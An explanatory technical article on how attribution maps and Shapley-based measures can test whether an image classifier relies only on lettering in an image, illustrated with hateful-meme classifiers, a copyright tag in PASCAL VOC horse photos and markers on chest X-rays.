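# Using attribution maps to test whether an image classifier relies only on the text in the image

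## What does it mean for a classifier to rely only on the text in an image?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "hateful" and "not hateful". Many of these images contain writing. Memes have captions, stock photographs have watermarks, X-ray scans have markers from the hospital that took them, and scanned invoices are mostly text. A classifier can sometimes get the right answer from the writing alone, and auditors would like to know when that happens. They often use attribution maps (also called saliency maps), which score each pixel, patch or word of an input by how much it contributed to one output of the model.

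Hateful memes are a typical case. In *Text or Image?*, Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024) built a classifier from two existing networks. RoBERTa, a language model, converts the caption into a list of numbers, and ResNet, an image-recognition network, does the same for the photograph. A small third network uses both lists to classify the meme. On new memes from the same collection as its training data, the classifier reached a macro-F1 of .79 and .83 on two datasets and .62 on a third, from Facebook. (Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1, penalises both misses and false alarms, and gives every class equal weight.) By one attribution method, the captions accounted for an average of 83% of the contribution to the output. The team then made hateful memes about well-known people harmless by replacing the person pictured, for example by putting Adolf Hitler where Anne Frank had been. They report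 that the labels did not change. The version trained on Facebook's memes scored .43 on these picture swaps and .75 on memes with an altered caption.

The classifier appears to make no use of the photograph, but the evidence is less consistent than the main figures suggest. Most of the altered memes came from Facebook's dataset, so they differed from the memes used to train some versions of the classifier. The version trained on Covid-19 and election memes did about equally badly on both kinds of change (.42 and .45). *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models* (Hee, Lee and Chong, 2022) had also found the opposite in the models it examined, where the image contributed more than the text.

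A classifier gives each category a number, called the output score, and the category with the highest score normally becomes the label. The text region is the set of pixels covered by lettering, and the picture is the rest of the image. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not for the intended reason. In MMSD, a dataset for detecting sarcasm, certain hashtags and emojis are shortcuts because they occur mostly in one class. *Think Twice Before You Judge* (2025) reports that a language model with no access to the images beats existing multimodal models on MMSD.

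### Lettering as pixels and lettering as words

Text can reach a classifier in two ways. Burned-in text arrives only as pixels, so the classifier has to extract whatever it uses from the shapes of the letters. Alternatively, a person or a character-recognition program first transcribes the text, and the model receives the words alongside the image. The classifier that Aggarwal and colleagues built works the second way.

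Vision-language models, which accept images and text and answer in text, process the two through separate pathways before combining them (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *Reading, Not Thinking*). The pathway that text takes affects accuracy. In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave such models the same 1,500 questions as typed text and as images of the text. GPT-5.2 fell from 69.5% correct on typed text to 57.8% on images, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell only from 81.9% to 80.3%.

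Researchers often speak of a "text modality" and an "image modality". A modality is an input channel, so these terms fit a model that receives the words separately. They are imprecise for text burned into the image, because the model then has only one channel and "the text modality" can only mean a region of the image. Removing the text therefore requires editing the image, since there is no separate text input to leave blank. A model can also receive the text both ways. If a meme classifier receives the caption as separate text and the lettering is still in the image, the caption enters the model twice, and some of the attribution assigned to "the image" may belong to the caption.

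### The claim and its two halves

Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning*, write a meme classifier as a function of its text and its image, and a version of that notation is enough to state the claim exactly. Call the text T, the picture V and the output score f(T, V). A classifier shows exclusive reliance on the text if its output depends on T and

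f(T, V) = f(T, V′)

for every picture V′ drawn from the data. With burned-in text, T and V are parts of one image, and the swap keeps the pixels of the lettering and replaces the ones around them.

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), the paper that introduced Facebook's dataset, gives the example of the caption "love the way you smell today", which is an insult over a photograph of a skunk but a pleasantry over a photograph of roses. A classifier that relies only on the text gives both memes the same score, so it misclassifies one of them.

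The replacement pictures come from the data for a reason. A grey rectangle would also be a replacement, but a model's response to an input unlike anything in its training may have little to do with how it handles photographs. The equation also concerns the score, which is stricter than the label. A swap that moves the score for "hateful" from .95 to .60 leaves the label alone, and an auditor who checks only labels will miss it. (Real scores rarely match to the last decimal, so in practice somebody has to choose a tolerance.)

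A broken classifier that returns "not hateful" for every input also satisfies the equation, so we also require the output to depend on T, meaning that f(T′, V) differs from f(T, V) for some other text T′. The audit's claim therefore has two parts, that the classifier uses the text and that it uses nothing else, and they need different evidence. One caption change that moves the score is enough to prove the first part. The second part covers every replacement picture, so a single picture that moves the score refutes it, while a hundred pictures that leave the score unchanged only make it more plausible.

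Attribution maps seem better suited to showing that a classifier uses the text than that it uses nothing else, since highlighted lettering is at least some evidence of use. But that evidence can mislead. In *Feature salience* (2026), watermarks stood out in the maps from all five methods studied, whether or not the watermark had been informative in the training data. Good performance on a damaged image also doesn't show that a classifier ignores everything but the text, because the classifier may be getting what it needs from the undamaged part. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), partly degrading the images given to vision-language models did not always hurt performance badly, but removing the images altogether typically did.

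### Three strengths of "the picture doesn't matter"

An auditor who reports that the picture doesn't matter could mean any of the following:

- It did not matter for this image: f(T, V) = f(T, V′) holds for one particular caption and photograph.
- It does not matter on average: over a whole dataset, the mean size of the change, |f(T, V) − f(T, V′)|, is close to zero.
- It could not matter even if the text were absent: writing ∅ for missing text, f(∅, V) = f(∅, V′) for all pictures.

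Two toy classifiers show that neither the single-image claim nor the average claim implies the claim about absent text or follows from it. Suppose a caption may contain a slur and a photograph may contain a hate symbol. The first classifier flags a meme if either is present. Replacing the photograph in a meme with a slur never changes the output, and if nearly every meme in the dataset has a slur, the average change is small too. But once the captions are deleted, the output depends entirely on the photograph. The second classifier flags a meme only if both the slur and the symbol are present. Once the captions are deleted, it returns "harmless" for every photograph, so the claim about absent text is true of it, yet for any meme with a slur, the photograph determines the output.

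Real classifiers can also score about the same when text is present but differ widely when it is removed. Breiteneder and colleagues tested several on Harm-C, a set of Covid-19 memes in three grades of harmfulness, and withheld the captions from a growing share of the memes. With every caption in place, an older model called MMBT had an F1 of 54.4 (out of 100) and their own model had 54.2. With no captions, MMBT dropped to 29.0 and theirs to 51.1. MMBT's drop does not establish that it ignored the photographs when captions were present, since a model can use a photograph to interpret a caption and still do badly without the caption.

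An average over a benchmark can hide differences between categories of input. *SurgCheck* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the image from models that answer questions about frames of surgical video. (The text here is the question typed to the model, not text in the image.) Questions about which action an instrument was performing, or on what target, lost little accuracy, because a question that names the instrument already narrows down the answer. Wording alone cannot resolve questions that ask for one anatomical structure by its position relative to another, because they require spatial reasoning. Some models depend almost completely on the image for some tasks. The open models in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) answered 40 to 69% of the basic questions with the image and 5 to 9% without it.

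### Why ordinary test accuracy cannot decide

The simplest example is in *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive article from Google's PAIR research group. Two models that sort cats from dogs perform about equally well on a test set of 50 images, where every cat image has a watermark in the corner. On images without watermarks, one of the models labels nearly everything a dog, because all the cat images in its training set had watermarks and it learned to detect those.

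Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) make the general argument in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a toy dataset of stars and moons. Stars always appear in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A network can separate them by shape, by counting white pixels (moons are smaller) or by location. All three rules give correct answers on test images generated the same way as the training images, so a score on such images can't show which rule a network uses. The network they trained had learned to use location.

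When a caption and a photograph carry the same information, a classifier could use either and score equally well, so its accuracy doesn't show which one it used. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) calls such information redundant, and distinguishes it from unique information, which only one input carries, and synergy, which exists only in the combination. Synergy also makes accuracy after removal hard to interpret. If the right answer is "yes" exactly when one of two inputs is on and the other is off, neither input predicts anything alone, and removing either one reduces the model to guessing. Someone who removed only the text would see accuracy fall to chance and might conclude that the model had relied only on the text.

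A common alternative is to train a separate text-only model and compare. *Prompts Without Evidence* (Vu and Balloccu, 2026) describes the usual interpretation, which is that if a model with one input matches a model with both, the other input is not contributing meaningfully, a condition known as modality collapse. In *Text Takes Over* (2025), a text-only model performed best on benchmarks for detecting a speaker's intent, and text alone was enough for roughly 50 to 70% of the samples. These results show that a model can do well on the benchmarks using only the text, but not whether a particular multimodal model does so.

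A gap in the other direction is more informative. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of .53 for the best single-input classifier on Facebook's memes, against .80 for a multimodal one. Facebook's dataset includes pairs like the skunk and the roses, where the same caption needs opposite labels, so a rule that uses only the caption can't label both memes correctly. But the multimodal classifier is also a more elaborate reasoning model, so part of the gap may come from the model rather than the photographs.

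The equation above is a case of what *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) calls counterfactual invariance, meaning that the output would have been the same had one part of the input been different. The equation is about pairings of text and picture that mostly never occurred, but ordinary test data contain each caption only with its original photograph. Checking that the output has no association with the picture once the text is taken into account cannot establish invariance. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes, 2023) proves that invariance implies independences of this sort but that they do not imply invariance. They do not even limit how far a classifier departs from it.

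### Where it makes a difference

In moderation, a classifier that uses only captions will approve a hateful photograph if its caption is innocuous. Its input also contains every transcription error. Breiteneder and colleagues ran three character-recognition programs on harmful memes and found word error rates between 52 and 81%. When they fed one program's output to MOMENTA, a meme classifier that depends heavily on text, its F1 fell from 52.1 to 40.8.

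In the best-known failure, described by Geirhos and colleagues, a pneumonia classifier did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common among some hospitals' patients than others'. Text in the prompt can have a comparable effect. Vu and Balloccu gave 12 vision-language models patient records and asked for a diagnosis of depression or cognitive decline. Adding material about a brain scan improved small models' F1 scores by as much as 0.66. But for the model they describe most closely, most of the gain came from being told in a sentence that a scan was available, before it was given any image. Replacing the scan with an unrelated image, such as a photograph of a dog, did not consistently lower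 the scores.

Whether relying only on the text is a fault depends on the task. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* reports that when a single component made a meme hateful, it was almost always the text, and for those memes a verdict based only on the caption is correct. Similarly, a program that sorts invoices from contracts is supposed to read them. Its users may still have a problem, though, because a classifier can rely on the text region without relying on the words. When Sun and colleagues rendered identical questions in different fonts, the choice of font alone changed accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, and handwriting lowered it the most.

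## How is an attribution map turned into a figure for text and a figure for the picture?

A figure such as the 83% that Aggarwal and colleagues reported for captions depends on the attribution method and on the rule for adding up the text's scores and comparing them with the rest. In an example worked through below, changing only the rule raises the text's share of the same map from 47% to 94%.

Many methods also need a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of a feature. The baseline is often black pixels for images and a mask token (a placeholder for a hidden word) for text. Below, f is the output score, x is the input, xᵢ is one feature of x (such as a pixel's brightness), and b is the baseline.

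### Methods that work backwards from the output

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, and it needs no baseline. But it measures sensitivity rather than contribution, and the two differ when the output has levelled off. If a classifier already rates a meme as almost certainly hateful, making a letter slightly brighter barely changes the output, so the gradient can be close to zero even on the word that caused that rating.

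Input times gradient multiplies the two:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a model that just takes a weighted sum of its inputs, this is exactly the amount by which the output would fall if the pixel were zero, so zero acts as a hidden baseline. On a scale where black is 0, a black pixel gets no score whatever the network does with it. Many meme captions have white letters with a black outline, and there the white fill can get a score but the outline can't. (Image software often subtracts an average colour first, in which case zero is a middling grey and the grey pixels lose their scores instead.)

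Integrated gradients makes the baseline explicit and deals with the levelling-off. The software fades the baseline into the real image in small steps, takes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients and multiplies by the difference between image and baseline:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, point out that the factor (xᵢ − bᵢ) comes from the image and does not depend on the model's parameters. They recommend computing the map with and without this factor, although without it the scores no longer add up to the change in output. Gradient SHAP, a related method, averages over randomly drawn baselines and points on the path from the baseline to the image.

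Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Suppose neuron i sends neuron j the signal zᵢⱼ, which is its activation times the connecting weight, and zⱼ is the sum of all the signals that j receives. Neuron i then gets back a matching portion of j's relevance:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) · Rⱼ

In the LRP-ε variant, the small number ε prevents division by a value close to zero. LRP-αβ divides the positive and negative signals separately and weights the two results by α and β, which *Feature salience* set to 2 and −1. The user doesn't choose a baseline for LRP, but zero again has a special role because a neuron with zero activation receives no relevance.

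Grad-CAM works on a coarser level. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids Aᵏ, each of which responds to some pattern in each part of the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the output over each grid to get a weight wₖ, adds up the weighted grids and drops everything negative:

map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

It then enlarges the result to the size of the image. The method needs no baseline, and its map shows only the places that raise the score. Two older methods, deconvolution and guided backpropagation, also discard negative signals, but they do so at every layer on the way back to the pixels.

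Some auditors use attention weights, which measure how much a transformer model mixes each word or patch into the others. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, argue against adding up these weights to get a total for the text and a total for the picture. Attention is never negative, so it can't show that a word lowered the score, and a word with a small weight may still have a large effect on the output.

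### Methods that change the input

Occlusion replaces a region R with the baseline and records the drop:

score of R = f(x) − f(x with R replaced by b)

Usually a window slides over the whole input. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on models that process documents. It used a window of 8 tokens (words or pieces of words) moved 4 tokens at a time for text, and a window of 16 by 16 pixels moved 8 pixels at a time for images.

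The choice of baseline matters a lot because the model has to process the altered input. To choose theirs, Saifullah and colleagues replaced between 10 and 80% of the features at random with each candidate baseline and kept the one that reduced the model's performance least. They reason that every baseline removes information, so any extra drop in performance probably comes from inputs unlike the training data. For LayoutLMv3, a model that takes in the words, their positions and an image of the page, this test favoured a mask token for words and an average image for the picture. I would caution that performance will also stay high if a baseline fails to remove the information.

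Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S keep their real values and all others take the baseline. With n features in the full set N, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In other words, features join one at a time in random order, and φᵢ is the average change in the output when i joins. The values add up to the difference between the full output and the all-baseline output, and a feature that never changes anything gets exactly zero. The cost is the trouble. Forty features form about a trillion sets, so software samples some of them. KernelSHAP, for instance, fits a simple additive model to the outputs on randomly masked copies of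 the input, as does LIME with a different weighting of the copies.

Three toy classifiers show how much the definitions differ. Let t = 1 if a caption contains a slur and v = 1 if the photograph contains a hate symbol, with 0 as the baseline for both. One classifier outputs t and ignores the photograph. The others are the two from the previous section, which flag a meme if either sign is present, min(1, t + v), or only if both are, t × v. For a meme with a slur and a symbol, the scores for text and picture are:

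| Method | Text only | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient; input times gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Every method gets the text-only classifier right. For the "either" classifier, the slur in the caption or the symbol in the photograph is enough on its own, so gradients and occlusion give no credit to either. Integrated gradients and Shapley values split the credit evenly, but they do the same for the "both" classifier, where removing the symbol reverses the verdict. An even split therefore doesn't show whether the symbol makes a difference when the slur is present. Shapley values credit the symbol in the "either" classifier because they average over cases where the slur is missing, and the symbol does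 matter in those cases.

### From a map to a text share

The first step for burned-in text is to find the text region. A text detector, normally the first stage of a character-recognition program, draws a box around each word or line. The box includes the background between the letters, so it is larger than the lettering. *Feature salience* did not need this step because it added the watermark itself, so its exact pixels were already known.

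Next come the sums. Let A_T be the total attribution inside the text region and A the total over the whole image, and let n_T and n be the corresponding numbers of pixels. Then

text share = A_T / A

relative importance = (A_T / n_T) / (A / n)

Relative importance compares the average pixel of the text with the average pixel of the image. Rearranging the fractions gives

relative importance = (A_T / A) / (n_T / n) = text share / area share

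so either figure can be computed from the other if the area is known. The watermark in *Feature salience* covered 1,983 of 16,384 pixels, or 12.1% of the image. A relative importance of 2 on that mark means a text share of about 24%, which leaves three quarters of the attribution elsewhere. When no score is negative, relative importance also has a ceiling of 1 divided by the area share. That is 8.3 for the watermark but only 1.7 for a page with 60% of its area in the text region, so the same number can mean quite different things on a photograph and on an invoice.

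Now take an image of 224 by 224 pixels with a caption band 40 rows high, which is 17.9% of the area. Suppose the scores in the band are all positive and sum to +1.5. In the picture, the positive scores sum to +0.9 and the negative ones to −0.8. The auditor can treat the signs in three ways:

| Treatment of signs | Text | Picture | Text share | Relative importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 1.5 | 0.1 | 94% | 5.3 |
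| Take absolute values | 1.5 | 1.7 | 47% | 2.6 |
| Count positive scores only | 1.5 | 0.9 | 63% | 3.5 |

With signs kept, the picture's total is only 0.1 because two large effects nearly cancel, which makes the classifier seem to rely almost entirely on the caption. A different photograph might contain only one of those effects. Absolute values are therefore safer for a claim of exclusive reliance, since opposite effects can't cancel. But small scores can't cancel either. Across the picture's 41,216 pixels, an average magnitude of 0.00004 is enough to produce the 1.7, and part of that may be noise.

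Signed shares can also fall outside the range 0–100%. If the negative scores in the picture summed to −1.2, the picture's total would be −0.3 and the text share would be 1.5 / 1.2, or 125%.

### MM-SHAP: adding up Shapley values by input

When the model receives the text as words, nobody needs to detect anything, because each score already belongs to one input or the other. MM-SHAP, the measure that Parcalabescu and Frank proposed, treats every text token and every image patch as a player in a single game and computes a Shapley value for each. It then sums the absolute values by input:

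Φ_T = Σ |φⱼ| over the text tokens

Φ_V = Σ |φⱼ| over the image patches

T-SHAP = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_V)

T-SHAP is a text share computed from absolute values. The baselines are a mask token for text and zero for the pixels of a patch. For p tokens and patches in total, the procedure samples 2p + 1 sets, so it runs the model 81 times when p is 40. It sets the score to zero for tokens that only mark the start or end of the text, because the models use them to gather information from both inputs.

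Shapley values are calculated from the model's output rather than its accuracy because accuracy can miss the picture's contribution. For example, a model that judges whether a caption fits a photograph correctly answers "no match" when given a picture of a dog and a caption about a cat. If the picture is deleted, the answer is still "no match", which is still correct. A test based on accuracy would therefore show no contribution from the picture, even if the model had compared it with the caption. Shapley values can register a change in the score that doesn't change the answer, and they work equally well on wrong answers.

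Amit and colleagues object that MM-SHAP discards the direction of each contribution and how the inputs work together. Their alternative uses the model's internal representations to estimate the unique information of the text (U_T) and of the picture (U_V), and reports U_T / (U_T + U_V). This share leaves out redundancy and synergy. It is undefined for a model that works purely by synergy, as in the earlier example where exactly one of two inputs must be on, because U_T and U_V are both zero.

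### InterSHAP: keeping the interaction apart

InterSHAP gives the interaction its own number. An interaction is the part of an output that arises only from text and picture together. With two inputs, the calculation needs four runs of the model: with both inputs, with the text alone, with the picture alone and with neither, where the baseline replaces whatever is missing. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, write out the terms for two inputs:

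Φ_T = v(text) − v(neither)

Φ_V = v(picture) − v(neither)

Φ_TV = v(both) − v(text) − v(picture) + v(neither)

Φ_T and Φ_V now refer to whole inputs and carry a sign, unlike the sums in MM-SHAP. The three terms add up to v(both) − v(neither). Ordinary Shapley values give half of Φ_TV to each input, which is why they came out the same for the "either" and "both" classifiers. The separate terms differ between the two. The text, picture and interaction terms are 1, 0 and 0 for the text-only classifier; 1, 1 and −1 for the "either" classifier; and 0, 0 and 1 for the "both" classifier.

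These terms also give the comparison relevant to exclusive reliance. Removing the picture while keeping the text lowers the output by v(both) − v(text), which equals Φ_V + Φ_TV. This sum is 0 for the text-only classifier, 0 for "either" and 1 for "both". It covers only one replacement for the picture, the baseline, but it is closer to the claim of exclusive reliance than any of the shares. The calculation also works for burned-in text, with the text region as one player and the remaining pixels as the other.

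The published InterSHAP score is a ratio, the size of the interaction divided by the size of all the effects. *MSCR* (2026) describes the version for whole datasets as a share between 0 and 1, in which an input's own effect is its Shapley value minus its interactions. With the three terms above, the share is

|Φ_TV| / (|Φ_T| + |Φ_V| + |Φ_TV|)

which is 0% for the text-only classifier, 33% for "either" and 100% for "both". Real models can have very low values. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports an increase from 5.78% to 7.32% on one dataset and from 1.34% to 2.54% on another after a change in training meant to encourage interaction. A low value rules out very little for the present purpose, since a model that simply adds up evidence from caption and photograph has an interaction of zero and uses both.

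A share also loses the sign, which is informative. *MultiSHAP* (2025) computes an interaction for every pair of one image patch and one word by averaging the same four-way difference over many sets of other features. A positive value means that the pair contributes more together than separately, while a negative value indicates conflict or redundancy, as with the slur and the symbol in the "either" classifier.

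### What else moves the percentage

The number of features per input can change the result even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose a classifier flags a meme only if a certain word is in the caption and a certain symbol is in the photograph. With one word and one patch as players, each gets a Shapley value of ½ and the text share is 50%. If the grid cuts the symbol in two and the classifier needs both halves, there are three players with ⅓ each, and the text share is 33%. Parcalabescu and Frank try to keep the number of features similar in both inputs by using more and smaller patches for longer captions, with 16 patches in most cases. InterSHAP avoids the problem by counting each input as one player, but it doesn't show where in the input the contribution lies.

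Saifullah and colleagues adjust for size differently. They add up the scores within each word or patch, then scale down the larger groups in proportion to their number of features. In their set-up, a 16 by 16 patch with three colour channels has 768 features, as does a word that the model represents as a single token, so both keep their full scores. A word split into three tokens has its total divided by three. This stops long words from dominating, but the scaled scores no longer add up to the change in output, and a rare slur would be scaled down just because the model splits it into several tokens.

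The map's resolution affects both where the text ends and whether opposite signs cancel. Many models cut a 224-pixel image into patches of 16 by 16, so the 40-row caption band covers two and a half rows of patches. Counting the straddling row as text raises the text's area share from 17.9% to 21.4%. Grad-CAM grids are often coarser still, at 7 by 7 cells, so each cell spans 32 pixel rows and the second row of cells is mostly picture. Summing scores within patches before taking absolute values also lets positive and negative scores cancel. In the example above, if the picture's positive and negative scores lie side by side in the same patches, its absolute total can fall from 1.7 to as little as 0.1, which raises the text share from 47% towards 94%. Kokhlikyan and colleagues note the same problem with words, which a model represents as lists of numbers. Positive and negative scores cancel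 when they are summed over a list to get a single score per word.

The average text share over a dataset depends on whether the shares are averaged or the scores are pooled first. Suppose the text gets 8 out of a total score of 10 on one meme and 0.2 out of 1 on another. Averaging the two shares, 80% and 20%, gives 50%. Pooling the scores gives 8.2 out of 11, or 75%, because the meme with the larger scores counts for more. MM-SHAP averages the shares. The average also depends on the inputs. For LXMERT, an older vision-language model, Parcalabescu and Frank measured a T-SHAP of 35.5% on photographs with their own captions and 62.8% on the same kind of photograph with random captions.

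The choice of baseline can by itself make an input's contribution zero. Hasić and colleagues search for small edits to the image and the text that together change the predicted class, and use the edited versions as the baseline. This avoids comparing the originals with blank inputs, such as a black rectangle in place of a photograph. But the search may leave either the image or the text unchanged, and an input identical to its baseline always gets a contribution of zero, however the model uses it.

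The scale of the output matters most for interactions. Suppose a classifier's log-odds for "hateful" (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "hateful" to the probability of everything else) are −4 with neither input, −1 with either one alone and 2 with both. Each input adds 3, so there is no interaction. Converted to probabilities, the same outputs are about .02, .27, .27 and .88, and the interaction share is 42%. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) avoids a similar effect in a survival model for brain-tumour patients by using the logarithm of the risk, because taking the exponential would create interactions that the network had not learned. It also defines the interaction with an extra factor of one half, so percentages from different papers are comparable only if the formulas match.

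An attribution map explains the score of one class. Saifullah and colleagues explain the class that the model predicted, which is the usual choice, but for a hateful meme that the model classified as "not hateful", an auditor may prefer the map for "hateful". With two classes, the log-odds for one are the negative of the log-odds for the other, so switching classes changes the sign of every score in the caption example. The signed share stays at 94% and the absolute share at 47%, but the share that counts only positive scores drops from 63% to zero, because the only evidence for "not hateful" is in the picture. With more than two classes, even the absolute share can change, since some features raise the scores of several classes. Hasić and colleagues therefore use the log-odds of the predicted class against all the others, which cancels anything that raises every class's score equally.

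## Have attribution maps exposed classifiers that depend on lettering?

Attribution maps have several times exposed classifiers that depend on lettering. In the best-documented cases, researchers saw lettering stand out in the maps, edited it and found that the classifier's output changed. The evidence that maps reveal a dependence nobody suspected is weaker.

### The copyright tag on the horses

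PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photographs for testing programs that recognise 20 kinds of object, such as cars, boats and horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two of these programs. One was a neural network that had already learned from ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that collects statistics about many small patches of an image and takes a weighted sum of them. They did about equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6 for the network and 80.5 for the Fisher vector classifier. (Average precision runs up to 100 and is high when a program ranks the images that contain a horse above the ones that don't.)

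LRP maps placed most of the network's relevance on the horse and its rider, but most of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance on the lower left corner, where the photograph had a copyright tag. The team then found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the horse images, all from the same online archive of horse pictures. Researchers had used the benchmark widely for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

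The team then edited the tag out of a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, which the classifier had correctly rejected, it detected a horse. Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's output.

In these examples, the classifier's output depended on the tag and was the same for a horse and a car, as it must be if the classifier relies only on the tag. This evidence also doesn't depend on how one interprets the map, which matters because *Feature salience* has since found that maps highlighted even uninformative watermarks. But the classifier can't be relying only on the tag across the whole dataset, because four fifths of the horse images have no tag and it could not have reached 80.5 without recognising many of them in some other way.

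Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest why the programs differ. The Fisher vector classifier keeps separate statistics for the whole image, each third and each quarter. A tag that usually appears at the bottom left gives some of those statistics a very consistent signal, and training can put a large weight on them. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes zebras and sorrel horses, so it had features suited to recognising the animal.

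### Clustering the maps

Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, so the same team developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups. SpRAy computes an LRP map for every image of a class and shrinks each map to a 20-by-20 grid. It then links each map to the few most similar to it and looks for groups with many links within them and few between them. To estimate the number of groups, it uses the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. If four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is much larger, the maps form about four groups. A person then looks at some maps from each group to work out what they have in common.

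The Fisher vector classifier's horse maps formed four groups. In one, the relevance was on a horse and rider, and in another it was on wooden hurdles and other parts of a show-jumping course. In the other two, it was on the tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other. Neither the photographs themselves nor the neural network's maps separated clearly into groups, so the grouping reflects how the Fisher vector classifier used the images.

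The team already knew about the tag from individual maps, but SpRAy revealed a fault in the neural network that they had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square images, so the software fills out other shapes by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes this usually produces a strip of plain blue, and the network had learned to use the strip as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the filling method strongly affected the output. This shortcut doesn't involve lettering, but it is good evidence that clustering can find something that people looking at the same maps have missed.

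*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) points out that SpRAy groups maps mainly by position. A watermark that moves from corner to corner would therefore produce several groups, and an auditor might not realise that they have the same cause.

### Averaging the maps over named parts

Hinns and Martens propose a method that tracks the watermark wherever it appears. A segmentation program outlines named parts of each image, such as the eyes, the mane and the hooves. For each part, their software calculates the average attribution per pixel, takes its absolute value and ranks the part against the others in the image. It collects the results in a Segment Attribution Table, and the tables for many images can be combined.

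To test the method, the researchers gave networks a shortcut for telling zebras from horses. Using ImageNet photographs of both animals, they added a watermark to a random corner of some of the zebra images, varying the text but keeping its colour and size the same. They trained several networks on different proportions of watermarked zebras, then tested each on images with and without watermarks.

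The tables showed a clear influence of the watermark once about 15% of the training zebras had one. Accuracy was slower to react. Up to 25%, it remained fairly stable, and the two test sets differed by only 3.6 percentage points. As the proportion rose further, the difference grew to 50 points. A network at that extreme labels an image "zebra" if it has a watermark and "horse" if it doesn't, so it gets everything right on the watermarked test set and half right on the clean one. (The perfect score implies that only the zebras had watermarks in the watermarked test set.)

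Over the same range, the watermark's average rank among the parts moved only from about 2.3 to about 1.5. The rank revealed the shortcut early, but it barely distinguished a network that could do nearly as well without the watermark from one that used nothing else. The change in accuracy is much more useful for showing whether a network relies only on the watermark.

The early warning may also be less of an advantage than it seems, because accuracy changes only when a predicted label changes. Comparing the classifier's scores with and without the watermark might have revealed the shortcut just as early.

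The method also depends on someone choosing the right parts. Hinns and Martens gave the segmentation program a list of 12 names, and for this experiment they replaced "neck" with "watermark". An auditor who had not thought of watermarks would have left that name off. The program's mistakes also affect the rankings, because one way of combining the tables ranks a part last in any image where the program fails to find it. Hinns and Martens found that six attribution methods gave similar rankings on photographs of Chihuahuas, but they warn that this close agreement can be misleading because all six used the same outlines.

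### Letters and arrows on chest X-rays

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that accurately detected the disease from chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out which features of the images the networks used. Their data combined 408 X-rays of Covid-19 patients, taken from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

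The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Simpler models had the same problem. The drop remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid-19 in it, which makes it less likely that the networks did worse simply because the Spanish test was a different task.

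DeGrave and colleagues made their maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. They used training X-rays of patients without Covid-19 as baselines, so the scores explain how the output for one patient differs from the output for a typical negative case. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the body is which, and these differed in style between the two sources. The maps also highlighted arrows and other annotations, which only the Covid-19 source had, but they highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the shoulders too.

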